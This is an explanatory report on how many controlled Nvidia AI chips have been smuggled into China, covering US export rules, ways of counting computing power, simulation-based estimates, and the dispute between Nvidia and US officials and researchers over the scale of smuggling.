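# How many AI chips have been smuggled into China, and how much they matter

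## Which chips are controlled, what counts as smuggling, and how totals are measured

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the powerful ones. Since October 2022 the United States has forbidden companies to export the best of them to China without a licence, and for most of that time it has presumed that applications should be denied. Some of the chips have reached China anyway. Nobody keeps a register of them, so every total is a rough estimate. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025. Nvidia and US officials have disagreed about whether the real figure is large or trivial. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly a result of people counting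 different things, in different units, under rules that have changed almost every year.

### What became illegal to ship, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. A chip is controlled if exporting it to China requires a BIS licence.

On 31 August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that Chinese customers could no longer buy its A100 or its forthcoming H100 (Fortune, 2022). A general rule followed in October. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes it as a ban on any AI chip equal to or better than the A100, which dates from 2020.

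That rule had two tests, one for a chip's arithmetic speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links, kept the arithmetic speed roughly the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. This was legal for about a year. In October 2023, BIS restricted both chips by setting a much stricter limit on arithmetic speed, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that the H20 has about 15% of the contemporary H200's arithmetic speed but unusually high memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its own memory).

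On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The US government reversed itself in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, so the trade did not recover. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia put its revenue under the new H20 licences at about $60 million, compared with $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the part of the quarter before the licence requirement.

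On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. For example, shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. BIS still presumes denial for the more powerful Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

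Very few chips have been shipped under the permission so far. Nvidia received a licence for small amounts in February 2026 and had earned no revenue from it when it filed its annual report. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's outlook of 17 November, summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), assumes no revenue from data-centre computing sales to China in the following quarter.

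On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that selling advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese parent company requires a licence, wherever the firm is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the guidance closed a gap or only restated the existing rule.

A bigger change took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for data centres abroad that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires one for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million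 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of arithmetic speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### Four sources of computing power

ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies' total computing power by adding up the four sources they use: foreign chips bought lawfully, Chinese chips (mostly Huawei's Ascend series), smuggled chips, and remote access, which means renting time on chips in data centres abroad.

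Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into mainland China in breach of US export rules. It usually takes two steps, diversion and resale. First, someone redirects chips from a lawful supply chain outside China, often by ordering through a front company. Then a broker or vendor inside China sells them to a user. Only the illegal export makes a chip smuggled. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, which is why there is a fairly open market for them that journalists can visit.

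The definition excludes several things that people often count as smuggling. Chips that go missing from a data centre in Malaysia are diverted, but they are smuggled only if they reach China. A Chinese-owned firm that buys controlled chips without a licence and installs them in Singapore has broken the rules, but the chips aren't smuggled because they haven't entered the mainland. Remote access is also excluded. It was generally lawful before November 2026, subject to limits on end use and to sanctions lists, and it is the largest of the four sources in ChinaTalk's central estimate. The new rule aims to stop companies getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Breaching it will be an export violation, but not smuggling as the estimates define it.

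A chip shipped to China before a rule banned it is not smuggled, because export controls apply only to shipments made once they are in effect. A company in Shanghai that bought A100s in 2021, for example, still holds them legally. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 A100s before the ban, and then roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS banned those. An old A100 or an H800 in a Chinese data centre is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, while an H100 is much stronger evidence because it was banned before Nvidia had begun selling it widely.

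### From chip to cluster

Reports of smuggling describe hardware in chips, servers, racks or clusters. A chip is a single processor. Hopper-generation chips (the H100, H200, H800 and H20) are usually sold in servers of eight, so an order of 300 servers is an order of 2,400 chips. Nvidia's newest systems fill a rack, or cabinet, with 72 chips wired together so closely that they behave almost like one machine. A cluster is many servers or racks joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job.

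The network connecting the chips matters more for training than for inference. In training, which produces a model, thousands of chips process data in parallel and must constantly exchange results, so the work is easiest when they are all in one place. In inference, which uses the finished model to answer users, one server or a few can hold a copy of the model and handle requests without communicating with other copies. Forty scattered groups of 200 smuggled chips can therefore do a lot of inference, but they are awkward to train on.

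The size of a useful training cluster keeps rising. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published in October 2023 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that training a frontier model required "thousands or even tens of thousands" of chips. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. By late 2025 the largest data centre in operation, in Memphis, held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

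### Counting in H100-equivalents

A B200 from 2025 is much more powerful than an A100 from 2020, so most researchers convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on low-precision numbers, which is good enough for much AI work.) An A100 is about 0.32 H100e, an H20 about 0.15, and a B200 about 2.5.

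Applied to ChinaTalk's estimates of lawful purchases, the conversion rearranges the picture a good deal:

| Chip | When companies could lawfully ship it to China | Bought lawfully | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to autumn 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.0 | 116,000 |
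| H20 | 2024 to April 2025, then under licence | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |

Chinese companies bought nearly thirteen times as many H20s as H800s and got less than twice the computing power, by this measure.

The size of a smuggling case also depends on whether it is measured in chips or H100e. One case on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions involves 400 A100s, equal to only 126 H100e. The largest, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro, involves about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate, equal to roughly 141,000 H100e. Half of the chips are B200s, which count as 2.5 H100e each and make up 100,000 of that total, and the rest add about 40,000. The same servers are valued at $2.5 billion. An article that gives 80,000 and another that gives 141,000 may therefore be describing the same scheme.

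Dollar figures also depend on whose price they use. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Epoch AI lists one deal of about 2,000 chips at about $50 million by the manufacturer's price and $103 million by the resale price. Sources often give only a count of chips, so converting to H100e requires a guess about the mix of models. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. ChinaTalk treated this as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would bother only with the best chips. Epoch AI converted it to 103,000 H100e, following CNAS's assumption that about a third were A100s.

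H100e also measures only arithmetic speed, but inference depends on memory speed too. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. When the chip is processing few requests at once, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so slow arithmetic matters little if the memory is fast. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the standard H100. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference, and if so, its rating of 0.15 H100e is too low for inference by a factor of more than six. Because the H20s are mostly lawful and the smuggled chips are mostly H100s or better, comparing lawful and smuggled computing power in H100e will tend to exaggerate how much smuggling adds to China's inference capacity.

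The unit also ignores the speed of the links between chips, so an H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia deliberately slowed the connections that training depends on. It is calculated from chips' specifications, which can overstate their performance in use. ChinaTalk's figures rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.77 of an H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whom McGuire cites, got about 60% of an H100's performance from it.

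Finally, totals differ in the period they cover. A stock is all the computing power held on a given date, and a flow is what arrived during a period, such as the chips smuggled in 2025. Most published "stocks" are flows added together. ChinaTalk's total, for example, does not subtract chips that have since burned out.

### How a simulation turns guesses into a range

No one can observe the flow of smuggled chips directly, so researchers calculate it from uncertain quantities. CNAS did this in 2023, and the later estimates use the same method, Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher gives each uncertain input a range, and a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case).

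Suppose, as an invented example, that public cases account for 10,000 diverted chips. Suppose also that investigators have caught between 10% and 50% of all diversion, with every value in that range equally likely, and that between 60% and 100% of diverted chips reach China. In one draw, the computer picks 40% caught and 90% arrived. Dividing 10,000 by 0.4 gives 25,000 diverted chips, and 90% of that is 22,500 chips reaching China. In the next draw, it picks 12% and 70%, which gives about 58,000. After many thousands of draws, the median, or middle result, is about 27,000. Removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results leaves a range of roughly 15,000 to 67,000. This is the 90% interval, the range in which the estimator puts the true value with 90% probability.

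The median is much nearer the bottom of that range than the top because the total comes from dividing the 10,000 chips already known by the small, uncertain share that investigators catch. If they catch only a tenth, the total is 100,000, while a high catch rate can only bring it down towards 10,000. The published estimates are skewed in the same way, for much the same reason.

The interval is also only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. The available evidence can't rule out a catch rate as low as 5%. If the bottom of the range in the example is lowered from 10% to 5%, the median rises only from 27,000 to 29,000, but the top of the interval rises from 67,000 to about 110,000. Real estimates shift in this way when news breaks. After the Supermicro allegations became public, ChinaTalk raised the low end of its assumptions, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

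## Nvidia's case that smuggling is marginal

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. In December 2026 he told the US Senate that smuggling was happening. Between those dates Nvidia also argued that smuggled chips were a bad buy and that there were very few of them. Huang's admission doesn't refute either argument, and they need separate answers because one could be true without the other.

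### Whether smuggling happens

Huang made the first statement to Bloomberg News in Taipei on 17 May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China*, 2025). "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said, as quoted in Fortune. He gave two reasons. The first was that Nvidia's hardware is too large to smuggle easily. Its flagship Grace Blackwell system, a rack of 72 AI chips, weighs nearly two tons. The second was that customers know the rules and monitor themselves.

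Nvidia used the size argument that spring against Anthropic, the American AI company, which had called for tighter export controls. Anthropic had written that smugglers hid chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia's spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", Fortune reported.

Weight is a good reason to doubt that people smuggle racks in suitcases or fake baby bumps, but little reason to doubt that they send them by freight. A two-ton rack already has to travel from a factory to a lawful buyer, and a shipping company can carry it on to China if the papers name a false buyer or destination. Diversion often works this way, through front companies. Huang's example was also the heaviest thing Nvidia sells, and an eight-chip Hopper server is far easier to move.

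Huang's later testimony weakens the argument about customers. He told the Senate that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. "Along the path there are sources of leakages," he said, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). So Nvidia's direct customer is often a server maker, which may obey every rule even if a later buyer breaks them. Server makers also may not know which buyers to refuse. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators that Nvidia might not have passed one of its sales bans on to the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

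By the time of the Taipei interview, President Trump had decided to cancel the "AI diffusion" rules, a Biden-era system meant to stop chips sold to other countries from ending up in China. The decision suited Nvidia, which saw no diversion, but an official could oppose the rules for other reasons and still think smuggling was common.

Nvidia kept to its position through 2025. In December, the week Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the company responded to a report that smugglers had built sham data centres abroad, passed inspection, and then moved the Blackwell chips elsewhere. Gizmodo quoted Nvidia as saying it had seen no "substantiation" of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them. This denial was narrower than Huang's claim in May, since it covered only one elaborate scheme and could be true even if chips were smuggled by simpler routes.

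When Huang made the May statement, the US government was already investigating one of Nvidia's customers, Megaspeed. US investigators suspect the Singapore cloud company of diverting chips to China, which it denies. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he learned of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports from a government timeline that in May 2025, the month of the Taipei interview, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June. An investigation does not prove diversion, and Nvidia may have had nothing conclusive, but "no evidence of any" diversion was a sweeping claim to make about a worldwide supply chain while a customer was under investigation.

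The change came on 1 December 2026, when House investigators questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

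Two days later Huang said it in public. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. "Regretfully," Huang replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying in his earlier statements, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. That defense covers only one customer, although his statement in Taipei was about all of Nvidia's customers.

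### How much there is

Nvidia's best-known statement about the scale of smuggling came in October 2026, after Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned B300 chips on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Nvidia replied that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (23 October). Nvidia thereby acknowledged some smuggling, in effect abandoning the claim of no diversion about six weeks before Huang did.

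Nvidia has a reasonable case that smuggling is marginal compared with its own sales. The largest diversion scheme that US prosecutors have alleged, the Supermicro case, involves servers worth $2.5 billion, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for a single quarter in November 2026. Nvidia's sales were smaller when the alleged diversions took place, so this comparison somewhat understates their share, but no known case is close to a large part of its business.

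The first problem with this is that known cases set only a minimum. Lava found 32 chips because they were visible on a network it could examine, which doesn't show how many are on networks it couldn't.

The other problem is that Nvidia compares smuggled chips with its worldwide sales. Export controls are supposed to limit China's computing power, and Nvidia's sales are so large that even a small fraction of them can add a lot to that power. ChinaTalk's estimates of lawful purchases add up to about 440,000 H100e. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100e, is about two thirds of that.

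Nvidia also argues, without relying on known cases, that its staff would have noticed if hundreds of thousands of chips were going missing. The company knows how many servers it has shipped, and its staff can visit a data centre, compare the machines there with the shipping records, and notice a large shortfall.

Huang relied on this method before the Senate. He said Nvidia had compared Megaspeed's inventory with its shipments during site visits and found no evidence to support the allegations, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the second hour of the hearing. But his testimony also showed the method's limits. Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and Huang said this first made Nvidia suspicious. He also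 said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press, and inspectors can't count machines held by affiliates they don't know about.

Teter told the House investigators that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would not fill one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and boxes do get mislaid. But fifty is also more than Lava found at China Telecom. If Nvidia tolerated gaps of that size at many customers, its checks could keep missing small amounts of smuggling even if everyone acted reasonably at each site.

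Nvidia has since developed software called Fleet Intelligence, which is meant to help identify where its chips are. This could eventually make the counting argument much stronger, but Huang has not yet given Congress a total. His written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and contains no estimate of volume. He told the House investigators that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about Blackwell chips in China, he said, "I don't think we have any conclusions we can make." If Nvidia has reached no conclusions about its most advanced chips in China, it is hard to see how it can be confident that the total is "a drop in the bucket".

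### Whether smuggled chips are any use

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips had entered China illegally. An Nvidia spokesperson responded on 24 July that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to a CNBC story republished as Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025). Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, pointed out that the statement did not directly address the scale of the black market.

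Nvidia's argument is roughly that buyers of smuggled servers would do better to get computing power some other way, because the servers are hard to maintain. A data centre has thousands of parts, some of which fail every week, and its operator needs replacements, software updates and sometimes an engineer who knows the system. Nvidia says it services and supports only authorised products, so the owner of a smuggled server has no warranty. As parts fail, a growing share of the machines stands idle and each hour of useful computing costs more.

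This is potentially Nvidia's strongest argument, because if it is right, it doesn't matter very much how many chips get through. The December testimony doesn't weaken it, since nothing Huang conceded bears on whether smuggled machines work well.

The prices paid for smuggled chips weaken the economic half of Nvidia's case. Smuggled chips can sell for twice the manufacturer's price, which does make the computing expensive, as Nvidia says. But people are paying that price knowing that Nvidia won't help them. Some may be overpaying out of desperation, but a whole market seems unlikely to keep doing so for years if the machines routinely became unusable.

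Whether a smuggled chip is worth buying also depends on the buyer's alternatives. A Chinese company can't buy a B200 from Nvidia at the normal price with a warranty, so showing that a smuggled B200 is a worse deal proves little. The realistic alternatives are weaker chips sold lawfully, Huawei's chips, or capacity rented abroad, and a smuggled server could be better than any of these even if it is a poor product by Nvidia's standards.

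The technical half of Nvidia's argument depends on nobody else being able to keep the machines running, and it applies mostly to large installations. A breakdown does less harm to inference on one or two servers than to training across thousands of chips. "Losing proposition" may therefore fit a big training cluster but not a small inference business.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in the debate over smuggling. If officials believe large numbers of chips are smuggled through Southeast Asia, they restrict lawful sales there, as BIS did in November 2026. They may also demand costlier checks on customers or investigate whether Nvidia broke the law. Nvidia also earns revenue from the chips it sells that are later smuggled. Warren told the Senate hearing that Huang had lobbied successfully to remove chip-export restrictions from the previous year's defence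 bill.

Nvidia also wants to keep selling to China directly. In 2025 it warned investors that it would "effectively be foreclosed" from China's data-centre market without a product the US government would approve (Fortune, 2025). China, including Hong Kong, supplied about 9% of its revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2026, down from 13% the year before (The Next Web, 2026). Evidence that smuggled American chips were strengthening Chinese AI would make further lawful sales harder to defend in Washington.

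Nvidia may still be right. It knows what it ships and to whom, and it has access to data centres that outside researchers never see. Its critics also have interests. Culper Research, a short-seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, alleges that China drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, over twice the share of total revenue that Nvidia reported for the country. A June 2026 letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee cites this allegation. Culper's figure can't serve as an estimate of smuggling because it combines illegal diversion with sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, and some of those chips may never have entered China.

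Nvidia's statements deserve more weight when they go against its interest. Huang had strong commercial reasons to keep denying that smuggling happened, so his admission is good evidence that it does. Nvidia would want people to believe that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" whatever the true number was, so that claim deserves about as much confidence as the figures the company publishes to support it.

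## The case of US officials and researchers that smuggling is large

Nvidia's critics argue that, even without a count of smuggled chips, there is reason to expect more than a little smuggling. Chinese AI companies badly want chips they can't lawfully buy, middlemen in the region have long experience of evading US controls, and the agency responsible for stopping them is small. The critics think anyone who claims there is hardly any smuggling needs to explain why, given these conditions.

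*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), the CNAS paper that estimates about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, gives the fullest version of this argument from motive and opportunity. The paper also uses press reports and online listings, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

### Motive and opportunity

They first argue that China has a long record of evading US controls, and their main example is chip sales to Russia. According to customs data, sellers in China shipped more than $570 million of US chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before. So middlemen can expand an illicit trade elevenfold in a year. But these were ordinary chips leaving China, and the sum is small for AI hardware. It would buy roughly 11,000 H100s at about $50,000 each, the price in one smuggling deal that Grunewald and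 Fist describe.

Huawei is a closer precedent. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, describes how Huawei got round a US ban by using the Chinese chip designer Sophgo as a front company. Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of silicon wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that Huawei obtained 2 to 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million of its Ascend 910C chips. This is a large volume, but Huawei only had to deceive one manufacturer, while people who smuggle finished Nvidia servers must find a seller, a warehouse and a carrier for each consignment, so the Huawei figure is a poor guide to how many Nvidia chips get through.

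The motive for smuggling is the performance gap between banned chips and the alternatives. In mid-2025 Grunewald and Fist rated the best banned chip at about seven times the training performance of the best chip that companies could lawfully export to China, and two to three times that of the best Chinese chip. Chinese chips were also scarce. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Permission to sell H200s has since narrowed the gap in principle, but *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of them had entered mainland China by November 2026.

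If this gap drives smuggling, we should see little of it while Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed, and much more after BIS banned the H800 in October 2023. This timing fits the testimony that Allen (2025), an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave to a House committee in *DeepSeek*. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

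Grunewald and Fist also note that only two of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. "Notable" here means state of the art on release, highly cited or historically significant, and the count excludes models with no public information about their hardware. This is good evidence that developers prefer American chips but very little evidence about smuggling, because the other 20 models could all have been trained on lawfully bought A100s and H800s. A developer that used smuggled chips would also have a good reason not to disclose its hardware, which would exclude its model from the count.

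DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), Senate testimony by a former National Security Council official, mentions similar complaints from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. These complaints are strong evidence of a motive for smuggling. But smuggling presumably fell well short of demand, because the bans would not be much of a problem if smugglers could deliver as many chips as anyone wanted.

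Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than the same chips in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests a fairly plentiful supply. In other accounts, buyers paid up to double.

Limited enforcement gives smugglers an opportunity. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist put smugglers' profits from just three reported cases at $140 million. Someone can set up a shell company online in a few days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose it. BIS has grown since 2024. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, gave its enforcement unit's funding as $122 million, with 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, but said they still had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The backlog suggests that known cases are only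 part of the total, but it doesn't show how large a part, since some leads will come to nothing.

China's motives and the weakness of BIS are good reasons to disbelieve a claim of almost no smuggling, but they can't establish how many chips were smuggled. In October 2023, the same researchers estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China illegally in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their 2025 median for the same year was 140,000, eleven times higher. The motives and the weak enforcement were already familiar in 2023, and the main change since then was that journalists had found smugglers selling thousands of chips at a time.

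Even with the press reports, the authors' confidence varies. They write in one passage that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but elsewhere they call a figure above 100,000 only "more likely than not", and their range starts at 10,000.

### What officials have said

Well before Huang did, US officials said publicly that smuggling was happening. In 2025 Kessler told TIME magazine that BIS caught "significant smuggling" but feared this was "just the tip of the iceberg", as quoted in a letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga published by the U.S. Senate (2026). David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House hearing in February 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026). Coalition for Prosperous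 America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* reports that Moolenaar said Chinese companies buy what they legally can and steal what they cannot, though he was talking about every layer of AI technology and not only chips.

In autumn 2026 officials began to question Nvidia's account. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that they had highlighted gaps in the company's checks on its customers. Much of the dispute concerned Megaspeed. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators to look for Megaspeed's servers, but two of them said they didn't have any, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said that, after visiting more warehouses, it had identified "substantially" all of the chips.

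On 17 November, 15 former officials and policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The signatories included a former CIA inspector general.

Other members of the same administration have said nearly the opposite of what Kessler and Peters said. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that server racks weighing two tons "don’t walk out doors" and that inspectors could easily verify where they were (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). In July he called concerns about diversion "wildly blown out of proportion" (Whitford, 2025, *US AI czar says chip diversion concerns are ‘wildly’ overblown*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that chip smuggling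 "probably gets more airtime than it should" (The National, 2025).

Yet within weeks the same government was looking for ways to catch smugglers. In Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), Kratsios himself discussed possible software or physical changes that would make chips easier to locate. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters story, reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert.

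The officials contradict each other partly because they were talking about different chips. Sacks and Kratsios were defending large future exports to partner countries, where racks of the newest hardware would sit in a few well-known data centres. Kessler and Peters were describing what their investigators were already finding, which included smaller servers sold through chains of resellers. Both pairs could be right about the chips they were discussing. But Sacks and Kratsios also made general claims about smuggling, and the weight of a rack doesn't support those claims any better than it did when Huang used the same argument.

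### The missing official estimate

The US government does not appear to have published an estimate of the total, though prosecutors put values on individual schemes, such as the Supermicro case. Kessler's written testimony of July 2026 gives exact figures for fines, staff and budgets, but none for smuggled chips.

Officials have estimated other parts of China's chip supply. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) used Kessler's official figure for Huawei's output in a letter opposing H20 sales. Factory output is easier to estimate than smuggling because it depends on a small number of plants with identifiable machines.

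There is no official total, so politicians and witnesses cite researchers' estimates. In a letter about Nvidia's chips, members of the U.S. House of Representatives cite the CNAS range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024. Under the heading "Massive smuggling, minimal response", Feith gave the Senate Epoch AI's range, which has a median of roughly 660,000 H100e through 2025. A think tank's simulation can be mistaken for a government finding when it is quoted in Congress. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI used parts of Grunewald and Fist's model to estimate resale.

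Intelligence agencies may have a classified figure, but none was evident in 2025, when Grunewald and Fist urged the Commerce Department to work with those agencies to measure the scale of smuggling. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thought the most important task of that December's hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. Huang did not give the number. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre.

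### Why the lack of proof is weak evidence

If smuggling is so large, one might expect more proof of it by now, such as names, serial numbers or chips found in Chinese data centres. The shortage of proof matters more if investigators would have been likely to find it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large trade and a small one seem equally likely at first, and that investigators would find no detailed proof of a small trade 95% of the time. If they would miss a large trade only 20% of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability of a large trade from 50% to about 17%. If they would miss a large trade 80% of the time, the probability would fall only to 46%.

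US investigators have been much closer to the second case. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can do inside China, where the best evidence would be. Researchers who traced American chips to Russia had help from Ukrainian soldiers, who collected Russian weapons and took them apart. Nobody is doing anything similar in China, and Chinese citizens who helped with such work could face punishment.

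Inspections outside China are not very reliable either. Allen cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who checked only the serial numbers would not notice the swap.

Exporters could have found out more, but the law gave them little reason to. A company faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies had an incentive to do the minimum checks and otherwise know as little as possible about where their chips went. Sacks has publicly doubted claims about smuggling, but the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location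 checks, reports him as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" because "it's profitable". Nvidia replies that illicit trade is "a burden on our business, not a benefit". Diversion did lead to the new export limits of November 2026, which supports Nvidia's point, but those limits came years after the sales.

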